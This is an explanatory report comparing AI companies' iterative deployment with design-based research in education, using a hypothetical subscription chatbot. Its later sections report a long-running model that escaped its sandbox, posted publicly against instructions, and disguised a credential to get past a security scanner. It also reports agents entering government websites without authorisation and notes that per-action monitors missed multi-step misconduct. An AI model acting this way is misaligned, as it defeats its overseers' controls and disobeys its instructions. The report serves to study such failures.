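# What iterative real-world deployment can teach developers about AI safety

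## Iterative deployment and design-based research: what each is and what it claims

In iterative deployment, a company releases an AI system to some users, watches what happens, changes the system, and then widens access or releases a successor. Several large developers work this way, but OpenAI has gone furthest in defending the practice as a way of making AI safe. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasts two pictures of how AI might progress. In a "discontinuous world", AI systems solve toy problems until one of them abruptly changes everything, and developers can only rehearse for that moment. In a "continuous world", that system is one point in a series of steadily more useful ones, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI holds that the world is continuous and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

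This implies that real use gives developers evidence that prior testing would not, and that the evidence is good enough to build on. Education researchers have argued about a similar claim since 1992, when Ann Brown and Allan Collins proposed to study learning by putting teaching designs into real classrooms and revising them as they went. Their method was first called the "design experiment" and is now usually called design-based research. Other researchers resisted it, and its defenders had to work out what a trial in a messy setting can establish.

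### The cycle from 2019 to 2026

In iterative deployment, a developer releases a system, observes it, revises it, and then widens access. Much depends on who gets the system first, and "deployment" covers several cases. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model for real work; in limited deployment, selected outsiders do; in public deployment, anyone may. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes much the same distinction. The company contains models in closed computing environments during research, monitors them closely during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misbehaviour "at scale" once outsiders have access.

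In 2019, OpenAI at first held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It moved to iterative deployment in June 2020, when it began giving outside developers access to its models through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model that stays on OpenAI's computers. GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, began there as a private beta. The API let OpenAI review what customers planned to build, limit how much they used, and stop those who broke the rules.

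*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022, describes OpenAI's early experience with deployment. OpenAI's staff had worried most about political disinformation. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company capped the length of the text that GPT-3 would produce. A pilot of long-form writing then showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the bigger danger. This sequence illustrates the method, in which a developer guesses how a model will be misused, builds a safeguard on that guess, tests it, and revises the guess. As is typical of such reports, OpenAI gave no figures for the pilot, so outsiders cannot check its claim about the cap. Meanwhile, people were using GPT-3 to promote dubious medical products and to role-play racist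 fantasies, uses that had figured less prominently in the company's forecasts. Around the same time, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API, saying it had grown more confident of catching misuse.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and later compared the launch to a Rorschach test, because people who expected a sudden leap in AI saw harm to safety while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. A few months after the launch, the company set out its case for iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It proposed to deploy weaker versions of the technology first, to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. It added that it would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

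OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) states the argument most plainly: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." The company could not foresee every good use or abuse of its models, so it would release them "to a steadily broadening group of people" and improve them based on what it learned. OpenAI meant this to add to testing rather than replace it, and had worked on GPT-4 for more than six months after training ended before releasing it to the public.

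OpenAI's own *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest full account of the cycle. It reports that in 2026 the company gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model did things that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, including finding ways around the restrictions of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from acting on the outside world. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It then trained the model further, added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can halt it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing before restoring access for limited internal use only.

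Anthropic, a rival company whose founders had worked at OpenAI, went from limited to public deployment in the same year. From April it gave about 150 organisations a preview of its model Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), and in June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards. Reuters reported in *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) that Anthropic had restricted the earlier model because it was skilled at finding security flaws in software. The restriction was thus meant to contain harm. A gradual release is not by itself a study, because a company can stage one purely to limit the damage and learn next to nothing from the stages.

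In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without authorisation. A week later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it announced the delay, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a leading model. The emphasis in 2023 had been on what a company learns after release, but by late 2026 OpenAI wanted part of the safety argument made before training continued. It still supported the older idea, having written in July that the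 episode with the long-running model "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

### What the companies say they gain

OpenAI's 2025 statement claims that releasing systems step by step helps the developer understand safety and misuse better, gives society time to adapt, and gives people useful tools. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need quite different evidence. A release might please its users and give legislators years to prepare without teaching the developer anything about safety, and a disastrous release might teach the developer a great deal. From here on, this report covers only what developers learn.

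OpenAI's position is more careful than its slogans. It describes lessons from earlier models, or from models trained by other methods, as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It also foresees models too risky for ordinary release. It might test these in secure settings, give them only to trusted users, or in some cases release tools that the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. The company therefore claims that some contact with real use is better than reasoning from theory alone, which is much easier to defend than the claim that every system should be released to the public so that the company can learn from it.

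Anthropic also values empirical evidence, but gets it mainly from sources other than deployment. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that rapid progress requires close contact with the object of study, and that safety methods are hard to plan in advance. But the company's main source of "ground truth" was computational experiments, in which it trained and evaluated models. The paper argues at length that safety researchers need access to the largest models because some problems and some remedies appear only in those. This is a reason to have such models in the laboratory, whether or not they are released. Anthropic acted on this argument when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. The company was partly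 worried that work done in the name of safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. OpenAI's doctrine gives less weight to that concern because it includes deployment among the ways to make AI safer.

Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to place because neither has publicly adopted learning from deployment as a principle, as OpenAI has. The closest thing to common ground among developers appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One shared element is a timetable for evaluations, which may take place during training, before deployment and after it. A promise to test a model again after release is weaker than the claim that developers learn about safety from release, because an evaluator can rerun the old tests without looking at any user's conversations. For some years Meta also published the weights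 of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run them on their own machines. A developer that does this can no longer see most of what people do with the model. In 2022 OpenAI made a related point, noting that its lessons applied mainly to companies that offer their models through an API.

### From the laboratory to the classroom

Ann Brown was a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, trained to run strictly controlled laboratory experiments on "rats, children, sophomores". Brown (1992), in *Design Experiments*, explained why she had moved from the laboratory to inner-city classrooms. She wanted to turn classrooms where pupils carry out assigned tasks into communities where they direct much of their own learning, and to study the change while she was making it. She thought laboratory studies of training neglected variables on which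 a design's success depends and ended too soon to show its main effects. She still valued laboratory studies for the initial development of a design, much as OpenAI still calls pre-deployment evaluations essential.

Her best-known design, developed with Joseph Campione, was Fostering a Community of Learners, a programme for the first eight school grades. Pupils studied a topic in biology or ecology, such as endangered species, in small groups, with each child specialising in one part. They then taught one another what they had found and used it in a joint task. Because the design depends on pupils working together, it cannot be tested on one child in a laboratory.

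Collins supplied the name and the philosophy. Collins, Joseph and Bielaczyc (2004), in *Design Research*, trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who in 1969 distinguished the natural sciences from the "sciences of the artificial", such as engineering and medicine. Collins took up this distinction in 1992 and classed physics, biology and anthropology as analytic sciences, which try to explain phenomena. A design science studies how human-made things behave under different conditions, as when aeronautics researchers measure the lift and drag of different wings. Collins wanted education to become a design science, like aeronautics, acoustics and artificial intelligence. Brown also named AI as a model. The comparison between AI development and classroom research is therefore older than the AI companies, and it began with education researchers looking to AI.

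In design-based research, researchers try an early version of a design in a real setting, observe how it works, and revise it repeatedly based on what they learn. People often use a design differently from how its designers planned. Researchers call what actually happens the design's enactment, and Brown and Campione used the term "lethal mutations" for enactments that defeat the design's purpose. No designer can specify everything, since teachers and pupils constantly make decisions as they use the design. For this reason, Collins and colleagues insist that researchers can evaluate a design only through particular enactments of it.

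*Design-Based Research* (Design-Based Research Collective, 2003) presents design-based research as a way to understand "how, when, and why" innovations work in practice, with each design embodying specific theoretical claims about learning. A later textbook chapter of the same title, from EdTech Books, lists the features scholars agree on, including a real setting, repeated cycles, collaboration with practitioners and a contribution to theory. The chapter also says that each adjustment should be systematic, so that the adjustment and the trial after it amount to a miniature experiment. A developer that changes five things in a week because users complained has iterated, but it may not have run an experiment.

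### Seven contrasts

In 1999 Collins described seven ways a design experiment differs from a laboratory study of learning, and he and his colleagues restated them in 2004. Each difference has a fairly natural counterpart in AI, where pre-deployment evaluation corresponds to the laboratory and real use to the classroom.

| Laboratory study | Design experiment | Counterpart in AI: evaluation against deployment |
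|---|---|---|
| A quiet setting with standard materials | A real classroom, interruptions included | Prepared test questions, against production traffic: the conversations and tasks that a deployed model handles |
| One outcome, such as the percentage correct | Many outcomes that matter | A single score, against misuse, factual errors, security breaches and complaints all at once |
| Hold all but a few variables constant | Find out which features of the situation matter | The same questions and settings for every model, against users, tools and instructions that differ from task to task |
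| A fixed procedure that others can repeat | A procedure that changes with experience | A fixed set of tests, against filters, policies and models that the developer alters along the way |
| A learner alone with the material | Learners among classmates and teachers | A model answering a script, against a model dealing with people, websites and other AI systems |
| Test a hypothesis | Build up a profile of the design in practice | "Does this training reduce false answers?", against a picture of what goes wrong in use, and how often |
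| The experimenter decides everything | Teachers and others share in design and analysis | The evaluator writes and marks the test, against customers, users and outside assessors who report what they find |

The two literatures make almost the same complaint about how outcomes are measured. Collins and colleagues objected to treating a multiple-choice test as the "bottom line" on a school, because a school may produce students who test well but hate mathematics. OpenAI's staff objected in 2022 that academic test sets for language models were often too narrow, measuring only gender bias about occupations, for example, or too broad, grouping everything together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions to evaluate systems meant to write text.

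OpenAI's long-running model provides an example of social interaction, which seems the least applicable of the seven to software. The company had set the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then followed the contest's rules, which called for a public submission on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. A test isolated from the outside world could have revealed the model's persistence, but not that a rival's AI would build on its result.

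Iterative deployment least resembles design-based research in shared design and analysis. A teacher in a design experiment knows it is an experiment and helps decide what to change. Some AI deployments have involved similar collaboration. For example, OpenAI worked with Khan Academy, an education non-profit, on safeguards suited to its tutoring assistant. Most users, however, have signed up for a tool, and are observed without helping to design the study or analyse the results.

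### Confounds, internal validity and transfer

Design researchers gain realism by giving up control. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the conclusions "uncertain", because many variables affect the outcome and nobody can control them all. Three terms from the theory of experiments describe what may go wrong.

A confound is something that changed along with the factor under study and could explain the result instead. If a class gets a new curriculum and a gifted teacher in the same term, the teacher is a confound.

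Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the change being tested, and nothing else, caused the result. Laboratory researchers hold conditions constant to achieve it.

A finding transfers, or has external validity, if it holds in a setting, population or model other than the one it came from. Collins and colleagues warn that a design that succeeds in one place may not succeed elsewhere. AI developers face the question of whether their findings transfer whenever they extend access from their own staff to the public or replace one model with another.

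### Where the comparison fails

An AI company sells the systems it studies. The Decoder, in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, remarked drily that learning from hands-on experience "aligns well" with OpenAI's commercial strategy. OpenAI makes the connection itself in *Built for broad benefit*, which describes the second phase of its history as the one in which it became a product company, deploying its systems and learning from how people used them. The belief may be true even though it suits the company, and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that revenue does not decide every release. But a researcher who withdraws a bad lesson plan loses some months of work, whereas a company that withdraws a product loses customers to its competitors, and it knows this when it decides what counts as a serious failure.

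The two also differ in scale. Design researchers already complain that they film their classrooms and never find the time to analyse most of the recordings. Brown could observe a classroom in person, but a public AI system has millions of users, and no staff could read everything they write, so software has to do most of the monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a system for the company's internal traffic with four automated layers, from probes of the model's internal activity to automated investigation, before any human response.

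Some users are also hostile. Pupils may be bored or disruptive, but they seldom try to use the curriculum to cause harm. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Such people adapt to the safeguards they meet and have good reason to avoid notice, so the developer is partly observing opponents who know they are being watched. Classroom research offers little help with this problem, and computer security would be a better guide.

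Most of the data stay private as well. Conversations with an AI system are often confidential, for good reasons, and the developer decides which findings to publish. In 2022 OpenAI was still "exploring opportunities" to share statistics on safety incidents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November 2026, under which the company began to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within a secure site at the company. This gives a few assessors real access, on terms that include rules about publication, but readers of a company's report still cannot see the raw data.

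The aims differ too. Collins and colleagues hold that design research should always refine theory along with practice. Diana Joseph, a co-author, ran a video-making club at a Chicago school partly to test a theory of what motivates children, and what she saw led her to revise both the club and the theory. A company can stop once its product works as intended, though companies sometimes go further. While repairing its long-running model, OpenAI found that its models grew worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that training against this kept the model within bounds for longer. This is a small piece of theory because it offers a possible reason for some of the misbehaviour, which other researchers could test on other models.

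## What trying a design in real use can establish

Imagine a company whose chatbot manages household subscriptions. When a user asks it to cancel a gym membership, it calls a software tool that sends the request to the gym, and then it tells the user what happened. One day a user complains that the chatbot confirmed her cancellation and the gym went on charging her. From there the company might go on to claim any of the following:

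1. This failure can happen.
2. It comes about in a particular way.
3. It happens at a particular rate.
4. A particular change has made it rarer.
5. The chatbot is safe enough.

The claims are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to support, and each needs a different kind of evidence. Much of the debate about design experiments in education is over how far down a list like this the method can support the claims.

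### One failure, five claims

The company needs only one well-documented case to establish that the failure can happen. It has to check the conversation against the tool's records and the gym's, in case the user misremembered or the gym lost the request, but it doesn't need a comparison group or a sample. Ann Brown used the term "existence proof" for a design that had worked somewhere, and thought it was an important first step but not a place to stop. One failure is stronger evidence than one success. If a new curriculum works well in a single classroom, a head teacher elsewhere still has little reason to adopt it. A single false confirmation is enough to refute the claim that the chatbot could not produce one.

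Explaining how the failure happens takes more work. The logs show that the gym's server timed out and the tool returned an error, but the chatbot wrote its confirmation anyway. To test whether the timeout is the cause, engineers force the tool to time out in a copy of the chatbot. The copy gives a false confirmation in 50 of 200 forced timeouts and in none of 200 ordinary cancellations. Because the engineers changed only the timeout, they have good evidence that it triggers the failure. They still do not know why a quarter of the timeouts lead to a false confirmation, so their explanation is sound but incomplete.

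To measure how common the failure is, the company needs a fair sample and a count of all the cases in which the failure could have occurred. Complaints provide neither, since many people never notice a small monthly charge and others blame the gym. So the company checks 6,000 randomly chosen cancellations from a month of production traffic against the merchant's records. It finds 12 false confirmations, a rate of 0.2 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.35 per cent. The tool timed out in 0.8 per cent of cancellations that month. If a quarter of those timeouts led to false confirmations, the rate would be 0.2 per cent, so timeouts seem to account for nearly all the failures. Had the sample shown a rate of 1 per cent, the engineers would have known that they had missed another cause.

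Next the company retrains the model to read the tool's reply before it confirms anything. Complaints halve the following month, but a large chain of gyms also upgrades its servers that month, which would have reduced timeouts anyway. To separate the two effects, the company randomly assigns cancellations to the old model or the new one, 30,000 to each. The old model produces 60 false confirmations and the new one 24. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, and the server upgrade affected both groups alike. The comparison would have worked even if nobody had discovered the timeouts. A developer can know that a change works without knowing why, so the order of the list is only rough.

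The remaining claim is that the chatbot is safe enough. At the new rate of 0.08 per cent, a service that handles a million cancellations a month leaves 800 people a month paying for something they think they have cancelled. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much they lose, whether they can get it back, and how often a human clerk would have made the same mistake. The claim also covers the whole chatbot, including failures that nobody has looked for, such as cancelling the wrong person's insurance. It therefore requires evidence about every serious failure, as well as a decision, which no measurement can supply, about how much harm to accept.

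### The case for controlled trials

The random assignment in the example comes from the randomised controlled trial. In education, researchers decide by lot which pupils or schools get a new programme and which carry on as before. Apart from the programme, the groups then differ only by chance, so if one does much better, the programme is the likely reason. By the early 2000s American officials strongly preferred this design. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Identifying and Implementing Educational Practices Supported By Rigorous Evidence* (2003), a government guide for schools, said that "strong" evidence that a programme works had to come from well-designed and well-run randomised trials. The National Academies' *Scientific Research in Education* (2002) left more room for other methods. It recommended careful description as a source of first ideas in areas where little is known, but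 said that understanding the effects of a large-scale programme requires a study designed to test causal hypotheses.

In a chapter of *Educational Design Research* (2006), edited by van den Akker, Gravemeijer and colleagues, the philosopher D.C. Phillips points out that design researchers often vary many factors at once, although the fundamental principle of research is to "control the variables". Each change then becomes a confound for the others.

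Shavelson, Phillips and colleagues (2003), in *On the science of education design studies*, held design studies to the same standard as any other scientific work. Researchers must supply warrants, meaning sufficient grounds for their claims to knowledge. Warrants are hard to establish when a study has many variables, spans several levels of a school system and involves a researcher who keeps intervening. Many design researchers justified their findings by telling the story of what happened, but the form of a story does not guarantee that it is true. Anthony Kelly, an education researcher who has written on both sides of the question, replied in the 2006 book that the paper aimed almost all its criticism at Jerome Bruner's work on narrative, and that Bruner was not a design researcher. This reply is fair, but it does not remove the need for warrants. AI companies need them too, because their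 accounts of deployment are often similar stories: the model did something alarming, the company made several changes, and the trouble subsided.

The complaint predated the government's enthusiasm for trials. In 1999 Levin and O'Donnell argued that education research was close to becoming irrelevant to both theory and practice. According to *What to Do About Educational Research's Credibility Gaps*, a commentary on their article, they partly blamed studies in natural settings that drew too little on theory or rigorous method, and wanted to repair the field with stricter methods.

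Kelly's own criticism, from 2004, was that design research lacked an "argumentative grammar". Sandoval (2014), in *Conjecture Mapping*, explains that Kelly meant the rules of reasoning that tell researchers how to apply a method and what they may conclude from the results. Randomised trials have such a grammar. Two engineers who disagree about whether retraining fixed the chatbot can settle the argument by checking that the assignment was random, counting the failures in each group and working out how likely chance was to produce the difference. If they had only a month of incident logs, one might credit the retraining and the other the gyms' new servers, and they would have no agreed rule for what in the logs would prove either of them wrong. Design researchers share certain aims, but they have used many different methods to pursue them, so they too lack shared rules for settling disagreements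 about data.

Sandoval reports that Phillips and his co-author Dolle raised a further objection in 2006, that a design experiment cannot evaluate a design and test a theory at the same time. A researcher who wants a better lesson changes it as soon as it starts to go badly, while one who wants to test the idea behind the lesson has to leave it alone long enough to see the result. Phillips's chapter illustrates the conflict with a story from a television documentary about the X-1, a plane American engineers built after the Second World War to fly faster than sound. The test pilot, Chuck Yeager, and his mechanics tinkered with the plane after every flight to gain speed. The researchers wanted to understand the aerodynamics, so they asked for a full programme of tests after each modification before the next was made. The project eased the conflict by using two planes, one to push as hard as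 possible and one for slower testing. Few schools can set aside a second classroom for this, but a software company can easily leave some of its users on an unchanged version while its engineers work on another.

Sceptics of this kind wanted to keep design experiments, but only to produce hypotheses for controlled trials to test. Some advocates have accepted the same limit. Daniel Edelson, who wrote another chapter of the 2006 book from what he called the engineer's perspective, says that design research is not a way to test hypotheses. He thinks it should produce well-grounded theory, and that a failed design can teach as much as a successful one.

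Brown anticipated much of this. She warned that researchers might, without meaning to mislead anyone, pick out the episodes that supported their favourite hypothesis. She also expected to have to separate the variables that were combined in her classrooms. She wanted to know which features of a design were essential, because ordinary schools would never reproduce all of them. As Kelly points out, she offered no method for separating the variables.

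### Discovery before testing

Phillips co-wrote the sceptical paper of 2003, but his chapter three years later defends design researchers against people who had taken scepticism too far. In his view, the campaign for randomised trials as a "gold standard" put nearly all the emphasis on the last stage of inquiry, when researchers test whether a treatment causes an outcome. In the earlier stages, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the "context of discovery", researchers find a problem, analyse it, try things on a small scale and arrive at an idea worth testing. Phillips notes that John Dewey and Karl Popper independently described science as a cycle that includes all these stages. Funding bodies like proposals for tests because applicants can state the sample size and randomisation method in advance, while researchers who are still looking for the right question can promise much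 less.

Phillips's main example is William Harvey, the English physician who showed in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood around the body through arteries and veins. When he began, Harvey could not have said what he would do, only that he wanted to know why animals have hearts. He answered each objection with a new kind of study until the case was undeniable, and he ran no trial. Phillips concludes that the early stages of inquiry often build a case so convincing that large-scale hypothesis testing may not be needed.

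Harvey's example is a good one for claims about mechanisms, but a poor one for claims about small effects that vary from case to case. He calculated that the heart pumps out more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains, so the same blood must be coming round again. That mechanism works in much the same way in every human being. The engineers who force the tool to time out are also studying a mechanism, and they don't need a trial on the public either. But they couldn't use Harvey's method to find out whether false confirmations occur in 0.2 per cent of cancellations or 0.4, or whether retraining brought the number down. Even careful observers can easily persuade themselves that they have seen an effect of that kind.

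Sandoval updates the defence by separating causal effects from causal processes. One view, which goes back to David Hume, is that nobody can see one thing cause another, and people infer causes from events that regularly occur together. Researchers who hold this view want many cases and a comparison. Sandoval adopts the rival view, that an observer can sometimes watch a cause at work. He thinks design research should mainly do this, and he offers a systematic way to do it.

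His "conjecture map" sets out, before a trial begins, what the design consists of, what it should get people to do, and what outcome that activity should produce. The middle step is important because a lesson teaches only if it gets pupils to do something that leads to learning, just as an aeroplane flies only if its shape generates lift. Researchers can then separate two conjectures that are usually treated as one: a "design conjecture" that the design will produce the activity, and a "theoretical conjecture" that the activity will produce the outcome.

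Sandoval's own team wanted young children to use evidence when they argued about science. The researchers expected that group experiments, together with lessons about how people know what they know, would lead pupils to ask one another for reasons. They had no good measure of the outcome at first, so they began by checking whether it happened at all. When they compared two classrooms, they found better arguments where discussion centred on building consensus, and they added rules of discussion to the design. For the chatbot, the design conjecture is that retraining will make the model read the tool's reply, and the theoretical conjecture is that reading the reply will stop it from giving false confirmations. If the failures continue, engineers can check whether the model is ignoring the reply or reading it and giving a false confirmation anyway. These two faults need different repairs, and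 a count of failures alone would not distinguish them.

The sceptics' worry remains even with the map. Two teachers differ in many ways besides their attitude to consensus, and a log of a timeout followed by a false confirmation shows only the order of events. In the chatbot example, the engineers could claim a cause once they had forced the timeouts and compared the results with ordinary cancellations. This was a small experiment, and they knew to run it because of what they had closely observed. Sandoval allows for this sequence. He answers Phillips and Dolle by treating design research as a series of studies, some examining the design and others the theory, so that no single study has to do both.

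### Whether the treatment matched the theory

Hoadley (2004), in *Methodological Alignment in Design-Based Research*, directs the criticism back at researchers who run trials. He argues that they often wrongly assume the treatment they gave was the one their theory described. This assumption is usually safe in medicine, because two pills with the same chemical structure are the same drug, but nobody knows what would make two lessons the same.

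Researchers commonly worry about whether a test measures what they want it to. Hoadley adds two other kinds of validity. A study has treatment validity if the treatment people received represents the theory under test. It has systemic validity if the research as a whole, including the conclusions people draw from it and act on, answers the question that prompted it.

He learned to care about treatment validity while building software for online discussion in the 1990s. In early tests, people with no instructions found and used every feature, which his team took as a sign of success. The team then installed the software in university courses, a museum and the lobby of a college building. In the courses, use depended heavily on the lecturer. If the lecturer summarised and answered students' comments in class, students took part even when they weren't graded for it. If the lecturer introduced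 the software, never mentioned it again and gave no credit for using it, most students ignored it. The team had thought of the software as the treatment, but came to see that the treatment also included the activities around it. If the researchers had given the software to a randomly chosen half of a set of courses, they might mostly have measured which lecturers talked about it. A later round of the project, on anonymous comments, led the team to reverse its interpretation of its results.

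The same thing could happen to the chatbot company. Suppose that, instead of retraining the model, the company adds a reminder to the chatbot's instructions to check the tool's reply, and a randomised trial finds no benefit. Someone then reads the conversations and notices that in long chats the software discards the oldest text, including the reminder, to save space. The assignment was properly random, but much of the time the model didn't have the reminder. Systemic validity can fail separately. If the company counts only messages that contain the word "cancelled", a model that learns to write "your request is on its way" will bring the count to zero while users go on paying.

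Hoadley shows that a trial can mislead people who have not looked closely at what happened in it, but he does not show or claim that looking closely can replace the trial. He recommends mixing methods, and he calls experiments a powerful way to infer causes wherever their assumptions hold. He thinks their results may be meaningless where researchers cannot control conditions or repeat a treatment. He also rejects the description of design research as "prescientific", as though it only supplied ideas for real scientists to test.

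How much of this applies to AI depends on what counts as the treatment. A company can give exactly the same model to a million people, which makes a model more like a pill than a lesson. But the model's behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and documents it is given, which vary between customers. A developer who randomises two versions of a model has good control over the model but much less over everything else, so someone still has to read the conversations.

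### Improving a design and judging it

Collins and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a design to improve it while it is still changing (formative evaluation) and evaluating it to judge it (summative evaluation). Design experiments began as a formative method. Researchers using them this way should revise the design as often as needed, but they should treat each major change as the start of a new phase, record the reason for it and collect results in every phase, so that outsiders can judge whether the lessons are believable.

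Summative work has stricter rules. To compare two reading programmes, Collins and colleagues would try both in urban, suburban and rural schools under a fixed procedure, and report the strengths and weaknesses of each rather than a single winner. They would require independent evaluators and suggest an agency modelled on Consumers Union, the American organisation that tests household products. They do not insist on assigning schools at random.

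AI companies tend to blur the two. While a system is in use, its developer changes the model, the filters and the instructions, and then cites the whole experience as a reason to trust the result. By Collins's standard that experience is formative. It may have made the system much better, but to support a claim that the system is safe enough, the developer needs somebody else to examine a version that stays fixed. OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors goes some way towards this. Evaluating an AI system also involves a difficulty that seldom arises with reading programmes. If evaluators find a dangerous fault halfway through, the developer cannot ethically leave it in place to get a clean result, and part of the evaluation has to start again after the repair.

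*Design Experiments and Laboratory Approaches to Learning* (McCandliss, Kalchman and Bryant, 2003) proposes moving back and forth between classroom and laboratory, as Brown had wanted to. Its best example began in the early 1980s, when Bradley, who worked in educational practice, noticed that poor readers were also poor at rhyming games. Weak rhyming might have caused weak reading, or the reverse, or both might have come from something else. Bradley developed a way to teach rhyming to preschool children. Bryant, a laboratory psychologist, then designed a randomised experiment in which a control group used the same materials in very similar activities but attended to the meanings of words instead of their sounds. If the extra attention or the attractive materials had caused any later gain in reading, both groups should have shown it. Their study, published in 1983, supported the view that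 early skill with sounds helps children learn to read, and it influenced both teaching and further laboratory work.

The classroom and the laboratory both contributed knowledge. The randomised experiment depended on Bradley's observation for its hypothesis and on her teaching technique for its treatment, but the observation alone would not have shown what was cause and what was effect. The paper advises researchers on both sides to agree early on what to measure. It distinguishes gains close to the lesson, such as better rhyming, from the distant gains people ultimately want, such as understanding a story. For a chatbot, the near measure might be whether the model reads error messages, and the distant one whether customers lose money. A change can improve the first without changing the second.

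Kelly himself came to hold a similar view. In the 2006 book he argues that design research can break the rules of randomised trials and still be valid, because exploring a subject is a different task from confirming a result. But researchers who make strong causal claims from design research alone must expect others to judge them by the standards of trials. Likewise, people who have run only a trial are not entitled to explain what happened inside the classroom. He suggests running small randomised trials at the points where designers must choose between options.

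This division of labour depends on design researchers knowing what counts as good design research, and Chris Dede of Harvard doubted in 2004 that they did. He described projects in which researchers filmed, surveyed and interviewed everything they could, an "elephantine effort" that produced "mouse-like insights". He also wrote, as quoted in *The logic of design research* (2017), that neither policymakers nor practitioners wanted what the field was offering, and that it had much "internal standard-setting" to do before it could defend an alternative to the official idea of science. Dede still praised the method, in *The Growing Utilization of Design-Based Research* (2005), for revealing a design's "conditions for success", the circumstances it needs in order to work. He gave the example of an antibiotic, which is a powerful design but does not work for a patient who grinds up the pills and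 rubs them on the skin.

Thirteen years after Dede's complaint, design research still lacked these standards. *The logic of design research*, written by practitioners of the method, lists five matters that remained uncertain, including how to carry out design research, how it differs from other research and why it should answer some questions better. It was also unclear how the method differed from what designers in industry already do, since they too test their products on users and revise them. Firms such as Google also run large experiments known as A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different groups of people. This is encouraging for AI developers, because a company with enough users can often combine a realistic setting with a controlled comparison, while a classroom researcher usually has to choose between them.

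### What each camp would grant

Judging by their arguments, all of these writers would accept real use as evidence that a failure can happen, provided the case was properly documented.

They would disagree about whether the engineers' reading of the logs is enough to establish how the failure comes about. A sceptic such as Shavelson would treat it as a hypothesis. Hoadley and Sandoval would accept it if the engineers had followed the process closely and stated beforehand what they expected to see. McCandliss would take it as a good reason to test the explanation in the laboratory.

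The dispute is hardly about prevalence, because design researchers typically study a few classrooms to learn whether a design can be made to work. Every camp's argument is compatible with estimating prevalence from a fair sample, which a handful of vivid cases can't provide. AI developers are much better placed than teachers to make such an estimate, because production traffic gives them a very large number of cases.

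The sceptics would not accept a design experiment's finding that a change reduced the failure without a controlled comparison. Kelly would agree, and McCandliss would in most cases. Phillips would allow exceptions where the accumulated case is as strong as Harvey's. Hoadley would also accept the comparison, once someone had confirmed that the model actually received the treatment.

No camp would let a developer conclude from building and repairing a system that it is safe enough. Collins would come closest to accepting this conclusion, but only after independent evaluators had tested an unchanging version in a range of settings. Even then, the evaluators would report a profile of strengths and weaknesses, and somebody would still have to decide whether the weaknesses were acceptable.

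## Finding failures that testing missed

Deployment best supports claims about discovering failures, because one well-documented case can show that a failure is possible. AI companies have real discoveries to report, but they sometimes claim more. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it had gained "insights we couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment". A documented failure alone cannot support that claim, because a longer test or a month of ordinary work by the company's staff might have revealed the same fault.

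### The long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff a long-running model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's July report describes two incidents in some detail.

In the first, the training contest, the model left its sandbox and posted its result publicly, against OpenAI's instruction. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up on posting publicly.

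In the second incident, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved. It found that their solutions existed but were private, and tried to recover them from the server that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. In both its comments to the user and its written reasoning, the model said it did this to get round the scanner.

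OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour partly because they suited models that worked for shorter periods. The model had needed an hour to get out of its sandbox, so a twenty-minute test would have recorded only that it had failed to reach the outside world. Previous models usually stopped at a restriction and went back to the user, so a short test would have been a fair guide to their behaviour. Many of the safety controls also judged one action at a time. In the scanner incident, each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence led to an outcome no user would have approved.

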